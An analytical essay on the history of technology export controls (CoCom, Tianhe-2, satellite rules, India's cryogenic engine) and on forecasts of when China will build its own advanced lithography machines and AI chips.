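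The Cold War export controls were in principle meant only to withhold goods that would more or less directly strengthen the Soviet bloc's armed forces. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review), explain how they expanded. After crises such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials wanted to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole. From the late 1970s they also paid more attention to manufacturing know-how than to finished products, which made it harder to exempt civilian trade. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still insisting on controls for personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

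Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom clearly failed if its goal was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal. They are less sure whether it succeeded if the goal was to preserve a Western lead in military technology, because the West kept its lead but might have done so without CoCom.

### Estimates of the Soviet lag

Early verdicts were cautiously favourable. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. In a 1981 book, Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped delay Soviet progress.

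Officials soon became more pessimistic. In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. In 1984 its director, William Casey, wrote in the CIA's *Technology for Peace* that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had shrunk from ten years in the mid-1970s to about five, and that the gap in military applications was even smaller.

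The U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how a powerful Soviet commission gathered requests from weapons designers and passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies. By the early 1980s there were more than 3,500 requests a year, and the agencies met about a third of them. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years in developing a new radar. The Pentagon concluded that the Soviets had narrowed the Western lead in nearly all key technologies, particularly microelectronics. But it also took the many unmet requests as a strong sign that Western security measures, including export controls, had some effect.

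Other observers thought the Soviets were not catching up. Gannes (1985) wrote in Fortune that the Soviet Union was in danger of falling further behind in microelectronics (*The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense*). In 1987 an expert panel put the Soviets 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that they were closing the gap (National Academies, *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*). A year later the Pentagon again warned that the Soviets were rapidly closing it (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*).

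Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. The Pentagon's warning in 1988 concerned the quality of weapons. The National Academies panel agreed that Soviet weapons in service were often as modern as Western ones, but it was more interested in the technology behind them. Many of the estimates also came from people with a stake in the answer. Mountain ran the policy he credited with a lead, and Casey used his figures to argue for stricter enforcement, much as members of Congress used the Mate 60 in 2023. The panel found the methods of the Pentagon's main study of technology transfer unconvincing. Its report, *Assessing U.S. National Security Export Controls*, added that reliable data were lacking even on how much American trade the controls affected.

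Mountain's estimate of two to five years is also ambiguous. It may be the part of the lag that the controls caused, which would be 20 to 50 per cent of the total if the whole lag was ten years, as Casey thought. Or it may be the whole lag, in which case Mountain and Casey disagreed about its size by a factor of two or more. Either way, the 1980s estimates of the lag do not help much, because they describe the lag with CoCom, and nobody measured what it would have been without CoCom.

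### Propellers for Soviet submarines

The most notorious breach of CoCom came to light in 1987, when American analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before. Investigators linked the propellers to computer-controlled milling machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case* reports that a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB had obtained the machines in the early 1980s. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. Senator Jesse Helms spoke of treason against the free world.

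The sale, which at the time seemed the obvious reason Soviet submarines had become quiet, probably improved a programme that was already under way. Two years before the scandal, the Los Angeles Times (1985) had reported that the Soviets began concentrating on quieter submarines about ten years earlier, well before the machines arrived. The machines may have improved the programme a great deal, but the quieter propellers are not enough to show how much.

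This case fits a distinction that the National Academies panel made. The panel thought that losing a few units of most products had little military significance, because the Soviets could seldom reproduce them in quantity. It made an exception for what it called keystone equipment, meaning machines that make large numbers of other things. Its example was the precision grinders for ball bearings that the Soviets had bought legally and, according to Lind and Mastanduno, had probably used to improve the guidance of their missiles. Lithography machines are also keystone equipment, so CoCom's experience with leaked products such as computers is a poor guide to the ban on them, and the milling machines are a better one.

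### Western machines in Soviet factories

Later writers mostly examine how the Soviet Union used the technology it obtained, and they conclude that it did not use it enough. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, published by the American Foreign Service Association, cites the 4,000 photocopiers that Xerox sold to the Soviet Union. A 1975 survey found many of them unused, while 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. Lind and Mastanduno describe managers of a chemical plant who made British exporters rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning the valve three times anticlockwise.

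Soviet incentives explain much of this. Managers had to meet production quotas, and installing a new process put the quota at risk. Factories also depended on suppliers that were behind, and secrecy kept researchers from learning from one another. Copying made things worse. If engineers need five years to reproduce a foreign chip and can't start until it goes on sale, they will be five years behind however many chips they steal. The Pentagon's 1985 paper warned that copying newer circuits would mean tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering the complex steps used to make them, so the Soviet gap in microelectronics might widen again.

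East Germany had similar trouble. *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2021) reports that in 1977 East Germany's leaders learned they were up to nine years behind in microelectronics. They spent billions on research and tried industrial espionage. When they unveiled a one-megabit memory chip in 1988, Western firms were already developing four-megabit chips. *Out of Sight*, a study of one of the country's most capable spies, argues that even the chip designs he acquired from Toshiba did nothing to narrow the gap.

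The communist economies did absorb some useful Western technology, but too little to catch up. In a 2020 study summarised in ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson compared the flow of reports from East German informants with productivity in different industries. They estimated that without the spying, the productivity gap with West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger by the end of the Cold War. American intelligence also judged in the early 1980s that Western technology was a major factor in Soviet progress in microelectronics and computers, according to an estimate released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*.

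*U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), a report from Stanford's Hoover History Lab, gives the least favourable of the later verdicts. It concludes that the Soviet Union's own failures were the main cause of its lag, and that even studies designed to look for an effect of export controls found no substantial evidence of a significant one. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by contrast, judges that CoCom in effect worked. AFSA notes that the Soviet Union lobbied hard against the controls, which suggests that its leaders thought the controls hurt the country. They could have been wrong, or have objected more to the expense than to the delay.

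There are also reasons to think that, even without CoCom, the Soviet Union would not have bought everything it wanted. Hanson explains that Soviet planners rationed hard currency, the Western money they needed for imports, and had to spend some of it on grain. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* notes that Stalin chose to keep the Soviet bloc out of the Marshall Plan, and that this isolation itself acted as an export control. *The Economic Consequences of Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2024) estimates that all the barriers to trade across the Iron Curtain in 1951 were equivalent to a 48 per cent tariff, but that figure does not separate CoCom from the other barriers.

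Hanson's "probably" has held up better than the confident claims of the 1980s. Officials then treated leaks as proof that the controls were failing, but a leak matters only if the other side can use what it gets. The later argument that the Soviet economy was the main cause of the country's technological lag is well supported, but it does not show that CoCom had no effect. A country that is slow to absorb technology falls further behind if it also receives that technology late.

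### The Soviet Union and China

Lind and Mastanduno expect the chip controls to do worse than CoCom, because conditions are less favourable in several ways:

- **Absorption.** Chinese firms compete in world markets and have shown in solar panels, batteries and telecoms that they can improve on foreign technology.
- **Trade.** The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so their firms lose more by complying.
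- **Threat.** CoCom's European members lived next to the Soviet army, while the Netherlands faces no direct threat from China.
- **Institutions.** CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once. Today Washington negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese firms can stock up while it does.

The points about trade and allies have held up well, as European opposition to the MATCH Act shows. In 1982 the United States tried to block European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told those firms to ignore the sanctions. Lind and Mastanduno see the same danger in the American claim to control foreign machines.

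Levin and colleagues disagree with Lind and Mastanduno about China's ability to absorb technology. In 2023 they thought China had problems like the Soviet Union's, including weak links between companies and universities. Chinese progress in chips and AI since then supports Lind and Mastanduno's view.

But China's ability to absorb technology also makes the controls more effective at first, which Lind and Mastanduno hardly discuss. Suppose a Western factory could make 100 units a year with a certain machine, a Soviet factory 20 and a Chinese one 80. Refusing the machine would deprive the Soviet Union of 20 units a year and China of 80. The skill that helps China build a substitute also increases what it loses until the substitute arrives. If CoCom mattered little because the Soviet Union used technology poorly, China's skill is a reason to expect the chip controls to matter more, at least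 until a crossing date.

According to the National Academies panel, another purpose of denying technology was to make the Soviet Union spend its own resources on military research instead of using Western results. The panel counted that spending as a benefit to the West. The spending was mostly a cost to the Soviet Union, like the bulletproof vest in Schelling's example, because the Soviet economy got little from such research beyond weapons. China may get more back from its spending on chips.

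Lind and Mastanduno also call today's controls "similarly porous". They have good evidence for chips, which smugglers can carry in a shoebox, but the comparison is weaker for the largest machines. The Pentagon counted more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that the Soviets had acquired by the early 1980s, while China has not obtained a working EUV machine from ASML. These machines are about the size of a bus and need regular help from ASML.

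### Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight

In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied and the department refused. The chips were for machines such as Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world, at China's National University of Defense Technology. American officials believed that China was using Tianhe-2 and its predecessor for work on nuclear explosives. Tianhe-2's owners had planned to add more Intel processors in 2015 and double its speed to about 110 petaflops (110 million billion calculations a second), according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*.

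When the refusal became public in April 2015, Electronics360's *Intel Blocked From Supplying Chinese Supercomputer* (2015) predicted that it would stimulate China's development of its own processors. The refusal appeared to have backfired fourteen months later, when China presented Sunway TaihuLight, which ran entirely on Chinese processors. It was about five times as fast as the best American machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How China built world's fastest computer without US chips*.

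In fact, TaihuLight was almost certainly under way already. It needed more than 40,000 processors of a new design, which a team could hardly have designed, manufactured and installed in 14 months, or even in the 22 months since Intel first heard about the licence. More importantly, TaihuLight's chip came from the Chinese ShenWei family, and an earlier ShenWei chip had powered a supercomputer in Jinan in 2011.

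Weaker evidence comes from insideHPC's *Feds Restrict Intel Processors in China* (2015), which quotes a Chinese laboratory director who said that China had planned a 100-petaflop machine by the end of its five-year plan in 2015. The plan shows that China wanted a faster machine, but an enlarged Tianhe-2 with Intel chips would have met that goal. The refusal may still have brought TaihuLight more money or urgency, but it cannot have started the project.

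Tianhe-2 is a better test than TaihuLight because it was the machine denied the chips. The university replaced Intel's accelerators with its own design, and the enlarged machine entered the world rankings in 2018, about three years after the planned date. The refusal delayed the machine and led to a domestic substitute, which is closer to what happened to Chinese chipmakers than the TaihuLight story is.

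Neither machine shows whether the refusal slowed China's nuclear weapons work. The university kept buying newer Intel processors despite the ban, and Lind and Mastanduno quote the analyst Gregory Allen, who called the ban "completely ineffective" against sales through shell companies. In April 2021 the government added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, including the Wuxi centre that houses TaihuLight and a Shanghai centre that designs ShenWei chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) says they were added for supporting Chinese military modernisation. The government was now trying to cut off the makers of the Chinese alternative, so it no longer thought that withholding Intel's chips was enough.

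### American satellites

In the mid-1990s, several Chinese rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites. American satellite makers helped investigate the failures, and a congressional committee concluded that their advice could also improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's rules to the State Department's much stricter rules for weapons, starting in March 1999. The stricter rules applied to sales to allies as well as to China, and to foreign satellites that contained American parts.

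The verdict on this law changed because of its effect on American firms. Lind and Mastanduno report that these firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005, and they blame controls that encouraged foreign companies to design American parts out. A large European manufacturer did market satellites without American components, and China launched some of them. But orders for dozens of satellites for two new telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar, had inflated the American share in 1998. Part of the fall would have happened anyway when those orders ended, so the controls do not account for all 22 points.

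An effect on the original aim is harder to find. China's Long March rockets flew without a failure from late 1996 until 2009, but the improvement began before the law and may have come partly from the American advice that prompted the law. In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could come off the weapons list without harming national security, and new rules followed in 2014. The new rules left the restrictions on China in place, so American firms still could not sell satellites to China or launch them on Chinese rockets. Washington came to regard only the controls on other countries as a mistake.

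The MATCH Act would extend American claims over foreign machines with American content, giving ASML and Tokyo Electron the same reason as the European satellite maker to use fewer American parts. They would find it harder, though, because a lithography machine depends on a few specialised suppliers, one of which makes EUV light sources in California.

### Rocket technology for India

In 1991 India signed a contract with the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos for cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold liquid hydrogen, and for the know-how to build them. India wanted these efficient engines to put heavy satellites into high orbits. The United States argued that the deal broke the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to restrict missile technology. In May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on Glavkosmos and India's space agency, ISRO. In 1993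 Russia agreed to withhold the know-how in return for space business with the United States, and sold India finished rocket stages instead.

Washington could reasonably call this a success for arms control, since Russia had changed its behaviour and joined the regime in 1995. Many Indians thought that the real motive was to keep a competitor out of the satellite launch business, and that India would learn to build the engine anyway.

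India did build its own cryogenic engine, but it took about twenty years. ISRO started the project in 1994. The engine's first flight failed in April 2010, and a later one succeeded in January 2014. India has since developed a larger cryogenic engine, which was used in the rocket that launched its successful Moon landing mission in 2023. Judging by these dates, the denial delayed India's space programme by many years, though perhaps not by all twenty. Some of the delay was India's own doing, because in 1994 Indian police arrested the head of the cryogenic project on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false.

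The denial delayed India's cryogenic engine but did much less to limit the country's missiles, which did not need that engine. Modern long-range missiles do not use liquid hydrogen, because crews would have to load it shortly before launch. India's long-range Agni missiles burn solid fuel. In April 2012 India tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometres, almost two years before the country's cryogenic engine worked.

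India's case most closely parallels the chip controls' aim of limiting Chinese military use, since Chinese weapons may also work without the restricted item. But it is a poor guide to when China might make its own advanced chips, because ISRO needed only a few working engines, while a chip factory needs machines that print thousands of wafers a month with few defects.

### What four cases can show

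These cases are useful mainly as warnings about particular mistakes. Someone who credits the controls with a Chinese breakthrough should check when the work began, and someone who reports a leak should check whether the recipient could use what it got. The cases cannot be used to estimate how often export controls succeed, partly because there are only four. In three of them, counting the European satellites, the target had a good substitute within about twenty years. Even if the four were a random sample, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of substitution would run from about 19 to 99 per cent.

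The well-known cases of export controls are not a random sample. People remember the TaihuLight supercomputer because it was spectacular, but they rarely write about a laboratory that gave up because it could not buy an instrument. Suppose that 20 of 100 export controls lead to a dramatic domestic breakthrough and 80 lead to an unremarkable delay. If writers record every breakthrough but only one delay in ten, they will have 28 cases, 71 per cent of them breakthroughs. A history based on those cases would suggest that controls usually backfire, even though 80 of the 100 did not.

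Comparing many goods under one rule avoids some of these problems. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied the 2007 American rule on exports with Chinese military uses. BIS had first proposed to control 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review, so the researchers could compare Chinese importers of the remaining 59 with importers of the 18. Affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by 55 per cent, which means other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost American goods. The affected firms' patent applications rose by 41 per cent, and related applications by their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled.

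Even this comparison is imperfect, since BIS chose the 18 partly because they mattered less to the military or were easier to buy elsewhere. The firm-level results also end in 2013.

None of the older controls combined a target as capable as China with equipment as hard to copy as an EUV machine. The Soviet Union faced similarly difficult technology but could not use much of what it obtained. India and the builders of Tianhe-2 were capable, but they needed small numbers of a product whose design was already well understood. Any estimate of how soon China will make its own advanced lithography machines therefore has to come from evidence about lithography.

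## Lithography forecasts and what has happened since

Forecasts of China's first advanced lithography machines go back more than ten years. They are hard to compare because "having a machine" can mean three things. It can mean having a prototype that engineers can switch on and test, even if it prints nothing useful. It can mean having a machine that prints accurately enough to make a working chip, however slowly. Or it can mean volume production, in which commercial fabs run many copies of the machine around the clock and sell the chips.

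ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV followed in 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). A prediction in 2000 that ASML would "have EUV" within five years would have been correct if it meant a prototype, but 14 years too early if it meant commercial chips.

A prototype lithography machine adds little to China's compute unless it leads to volume production, and it may not. The Chinese state began backing SMEE to build lithography machines in 2002, and SMEE had a prototype for 90-nanometre chips in 2011. AI Futures Project finds that the machine has had negligible sales since. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had tested the country's lithography machines, and that no chipmaker dared to use one in its fab.

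### What forecasters predicted and when

The Chinese government set the earliest dates. Its 2015 roadmap included targets for immersion DUV and EUV machines and called for Chinese firms to supply half of the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020, according to CSIS.

The best-known sceptical forecast came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In the December 2019 brief *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) wrote that China "very likely will fail" to build a competitive lithography industry within the next decade, which ends in December 2029. Khan cited a shortage of skilled engineers, the difficulty of the technology and the advantages of established firms.

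Khan also forecast that if America, the Netherlands and Japan withheld their advanced chipmaking equipment, Chinese fabs would eventually be unable to make anything finer than 90 nanometres. That condition was never met, because ASML kept selling immersion machines to China, so SMIC's 7-nanometre chips do not refute the forecast.

ASML's chief executives have been less precise. In 2024 the company's chief executive put China 10 to 15 years behind. In April 2025 Christophe Fouquet said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, a forecast too vague to be proved wrong. ASML has a commercial interest in what people believe about China's progress, since its shareholders want to hear that rivals are far behind.

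In March 2026 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have entirely domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. AI Futures Project objects that "pre-commercial" would have described ASML's own EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. Patel's EUV forecast could therefore come true a decade or more before China makes EUV chips in quantity.

Several newer dates come from reports on Chinese firms' plans. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* covers the plans of Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned firm that has begun to make immersion machines. Langdao Silex, a start-up, expects to sell an EUV light source in three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. South Korean specialists quoted in The Tribune's *Experts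 see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Deadline | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese roadmap | 2015 | Half of 90 nm lithography machines Chinese-made | Before 2020 | Missed |
| Chinese roadmap | 2015 | Chinese immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 | Missed |
| Chinese roadmap | 2015 | Chinese EUV machines | Before 2030 | Open |
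| Khan | December 2019 | No competitive Chinese lithography industry | December 2029 | Open, on course |
| ASML's chief executive | 2024 | China 10 to 15 years behind | 2034–2039 | Open |
| Chinese media | March 2025 | Huawei EUV trial production, then mass production | 2025, 2026 | Missed, on all public evidence |
| Fouquet | April 2025 | "Many, many years" | None | Cannot be checked |
| Chinese government, in Reuters | December 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 | Open |
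| People close to the EUV project | December 2025 | The same | 2030 | Open |
| Patel | March 2026 | All-Chinese DUV and "pre-commercial" EUV machines | 2030 | Open |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Chinese DUV machines making 7 nm chips in volume | 2032–2038 | Open |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Chinese EUV machines making 5 nm chips in volume | 2037–2044 | Open |
| Aishengna's plan | July 2026 | About 5 immersion machines, then about 20 | 2026, 2027 | Open |
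| Langdao Silex | October 2026 | EUV light source on the market | 2029–2031 | Open |
| Korean specialists | October 2026 | No viable Chinese EUV machine | 2036 | Open |
| lithos_graphein | November 2026 | No Chinese equal of the banned immersion machines | 2030 | Open |

Every forecast that has come due predicted early Chinese success, and every one failed. Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed the rumour about Huawei. This record makes the sceptics look better than it should, because forecasts of early success come due first. A forecast that China will have a machine by 2025 can fail in 2025, but a forecast that it will not have one before 2035 cannot be confirmed until 2035. No Chinese breakthrough has refuted the sceptics so far, but most of the period their forecasts cover is still to come.

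One of Khan's reasons has also weakened since 2019. He wrote in a note that the critical bottleneck, ahead of blueprints and money, was know-how, meaning what engineers learn only by doing the work. He left open how quickly China could import it. In 2019, China began a drive to recruit chip specialists abroad, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and hired several ASML veterans.

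### Measuring China against ASML's past

AI Futures Project explains its forecast in the most detail. It starts from the date when China reached an early stage and adds the time the global industry or ASML needed to get from a similar stage to commercial production.

| Machine and method | Starting point elsewhere | End point | Gap | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, whole industry | First DUV research machine, 1988 | TSMC's 7 nm chips, 2018 | 30 years | SMEE founded, 2002 | 2032 |
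| DUV, whole industry | ASML's first DUV machine, 1991 | TSMC's 7 nm chips, 2018 | 27 years | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, by machine | ASML's machines of 2007 | First 7 nm-capable machine, 2015 | 8 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| DUV, by machine | ASML's machines of 2007 | TSMC's 7 nm chips, 2018 | 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, whole industry | Research consortium, 1997 | TSMC's 5 nm chips, 2020 | 23 years | National plan, 2015 | 2038 |
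| EUV, whole industry | Research consortium, 1997 | TSMC's 5 nm chips, 2020 | 23 years | Serious development, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, by machine | ASML's demonstration machine, 2008 | TSMC's 5 nm chips, 2020 | 12 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, by machine | ASML's demonstration machine, 2006 | TSMC's 5 nm chips, 2020 | 14 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

Dating China's EUV effort from 2021 instead of 2015 shifts the forecast by six years. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* placed China even earlier on ASML's path. If China was at ASML's 2004 stage in 2026 and moved at ASML's pace, it would take 16 years to reach ASML's 2020 stage, arriving in 2042.

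These figures assume that China moves at ASML's pace. China would have to move 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast to reach volume EUV production in 2030, five years after the Shenzhen prototype. For immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, it would have to move 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast, though neither pace is impossible.

There are several reasons to expect China to move faster than ASML did. Its engineers know which approaches worked, so they can skip the liquid xenon that ASML tried before it settled on tin droplets. They can take apart ASML machines already in the country, and Chinese hackers have broken into ASML more than once. The state's chip fund has $48 billion to spend in its current phase, and lithography is an explicit target. AI may also speed up the software, simulation and laboratory work, though AI Futures Project considers the size of this effect very uncertain.

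ASML had other advantages. It developed its machines with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the world's best chipmakers, while SMIC is still catching up. If a wafer comes out badly, SMIC's engineers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused the defect. ASML's suppliers, such as Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, already led their fields. Chinese firms supply less than 1 per cent of the light-sensitive films even for ordinary DUV machines, so a Chinese EUV machine might still depend on film from Japan.

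Nobody has a good way to weigh these advantages against the handicaps. Because China knows the path ASML took, the early end of each range looks more plausible to me than the late end, but volume EUV production by 2030 remains unlikely.

### The prototype in Shenzhen and the light source in Shanghai

In early 2025 a team of former ASML engineers finished an EUV prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, Reuters reported that December. The machine fills almost an entire factory floor and could generate extreme ultraviolet light, but it had not made a working chip. Reuters compared the project's 2030 date for a first working chip with the decade that analysts had expected China to take to match the West. These are different milestones, so both forecasts could be right.

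Reuters reports that the team salvages parts from old ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them, each with a camera over the desk, and earn a bonus when they succeed. The optics are the weakest point. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so the machine needs mirrors, and Zeiss takes months to make one. Salvage can supply one prototype but not a production line, because an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

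In October 2026 Langdao Silex showed its light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai but did not switch it on. The device fires a laser at tiny metal droplets to make a hot plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. The company claims more than 15 watts of output, over 100 hours of continuous operation and 90 per cent Chinese components.

Power matters because the film on a wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a weaker source needs longer exposures. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts. If exposure took up all of a machine's time, one that printed 200 wafers an hour at 500 watts would print only six at 15 watts. The real comparison is probably worse for Langdao, because it appears to measure power at the plasma, while ASML measures it after a mirror has collected the light and some has been lost.

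ASML's demonstration machines had light sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and an early production model had only 11 watts in 2012. ASML introduced 250-watt sources in 2018 and 2019. Langdao hopes to sell its light source, which is only one part of a lithography machine, within three to five years, while ASML and its supplier Cymer needed six or seven years to get from 11 watts to 250.

Chinese firms and officials also have reasons to exaggerate. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that good news helps local governments, universities and companies win money and recognition from Beijing. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks such announcements may also be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. These doubts apply to the Langdao source but much less to the Shenzhen prototype, whose builders kept it secret and even gave recruits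 identity cards in false names.

### Chinese immersion machines

China has come closer to mass-producing immersion DUV machines. By September 2025, SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a firm linked to Huawei. Aishengna, which the government set up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan from two state-owned shareholders, then absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. A source told Reuters in July 2026 that Aishengna had begun mass-producing machines intended for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. ASML's shares fell 8 per cent on the first report.

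Aishengna plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, so "mass production" is a generous term. Even the 2027 target is less than a quarter of the number of machines Chinese fabs are thought to have imported from ASML in 2025. The same source said Aishengna's machines needed more testing and were far behind ASML's.

A month earlier, AI Futures Project had expected Yuliangsheng to offer a machine in 2027 similar to one ASML brought out in 2009. Such a machine could make 28-nanometre chips, and perhaps somewhat finer ones at a poor yield, but it would be some way from making 7-nanometre chips in volume. The news from Aishengna brought the start of production forward but did not contradict the forecast of a 7-nanometre machine between 2033 and 2036. The merger may be more important, because AI Futures Project had worried that China was spreading its engineers over too many competing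 projects.

China's own chip industry does not seem to expect much more. A group of Chinese academics and executives, including some from Naura and YMTC, proposed that the national plan running to 2030 aim for a complete domestic supply chain at 28 nanometres, stable production at 14, and a trial line at 7. Volume production could follow a few years after a trial line in 2030.

If SMIC regularly used a Chinese lithography machine, that would be better evidence of progress than any announcement. In 2023 an SMEE shareholder said online that the company had a 28-nanometre machine, but the post quickly disappeared. Ahn says he has not yet heard of a Chinese machine of that generation being used in mass production.

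### What printing in several passes costs

Until these machines are ready, China depends on ASML's. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a House hearing that Chinese firms make all their advanced AI chips and the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them on ASML immersion machines.

Chris Mack, a lithography expert interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, cites an industry rule of thumb that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more. The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7-nanometre chip, including about a dozen critical ones that need two or four exposures each without EUV. Quadrupling twelve steps adds 36 exposures, for a total of about 116, or 45 per cent more. The proportional increase in immersion machine time is larger,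 because older machines can handle many of the easy steps. The institute estimates that the immersion machine time needed is 1.5 to 2 times TSMC's.

Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of misalignment. If each critical exposure had a 98 per cent chance of causing no fatal fault (an invented figure), a chip with 12 critical exposures would come out right 78 per cent of the time, and one with 48 only 38 per cent. Designers can reduce the faults by leaving more space between features, but then each chip is bigger and fewer fit on a wafer.

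The estimates for SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process, N+3, are consistent with this. If its wafers cost 45 per cent more than TSMC's and yield a third as many good chips, each good chip costs more than four times as much. The American Enterprise Institute puts SMIC's yield as low as 20 per cent. N+3 is also less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes, so even the good chips are inferior.

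According to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, SMIC has used multiple lithography passes to space transistor gates more closely than Intel does in its newest processors. That does not make SMIC's chips better, since a chip's performance and cost depend on much more than gate spacing.

Mack doubts that 3- or 2-nanometre chips can be economically viable without EUV. China could still make them at a loss. It could also follow Micron, the American memory maker, which designed competitive memory chips around DUV machines. Memory chips are easier to make this way, though, because their structures repeat, and Micron itself has since adopted EUV. Tom's Hardware also reports a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that China, without EUV machines, will supply 70 per cent of its own AI chips by 2030, up from 42 per cent in 2025.

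### How many AI chips China's machines could make

Nick Brown and Saif Khan, who wrote the 2019 forecast, have estimated how much China could make with immersion machines it has already bought. Their report for the think tank CTS calculates a ceiling set by lithography alone. A simplified version of such a calculation is

chips a year = machines × exposures per machine ÷ exposures per wafer × good chips per wafer × share given to AI

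The calculation's main inputs are the 343 imported machines, about 270 of them NXT:1980i models, and the recent import rate of about 90 a year. Brown told ChinaTalk that it assumes China eventually makes its own etching and deposition tools, so that only lithography holds it back. He also assumes that Chinese firms cannot build enough good immersion machines of their own until some way into the 2030s.

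On these assumptions, China could not match American AI chip production up to 2035 with its present machines. Even if every machine moved to an advanced fab and made only AI chips, China would produce about a tenth as much. Brown considers near parity possible within a decade, but that would require continued imports, a levelling off of American production, faster growth in Chinese production, and a decision by Beijing to give AI chips priority.

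If China bought 90 machines a year for another ten years, its total would rise from 343 to 1,243, or 3.6 times as many. If output rose in proportion, it would go from a tenth of American production to a little over a third. At 50 machines a year, which may be more realistic after the fall in China's purchases this year, it would reach about a quarter. Parity would also require better yields, a larger share of output for AI or slower American growth.

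The result also depends heavily on American growth. At the CTS rate of 100,000 Ascend 910C chips a year for each NXT:1980i, 270 machines could support 27 million a year. That is almost as many chips as the thirty million H100-equivalents America has accumulated so far, though the two units differ. For 27 million to be only a tenth of American output, America would have to make the equivalent of some 270 million a year, so the one-tenth figure presumably describes the 2030s.

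Critics also dispute the inputs. Tom's Hardware finds the total of 343 plausible but some other estimates questionable, and notes that nobody knows how many of the advanced machines are running. If these doubts are justified, or if the count includes retired machines, the ceiling would be lower. It would be higher if China buys more second-hand machines or if Aishengna improves faster than CTS expects.

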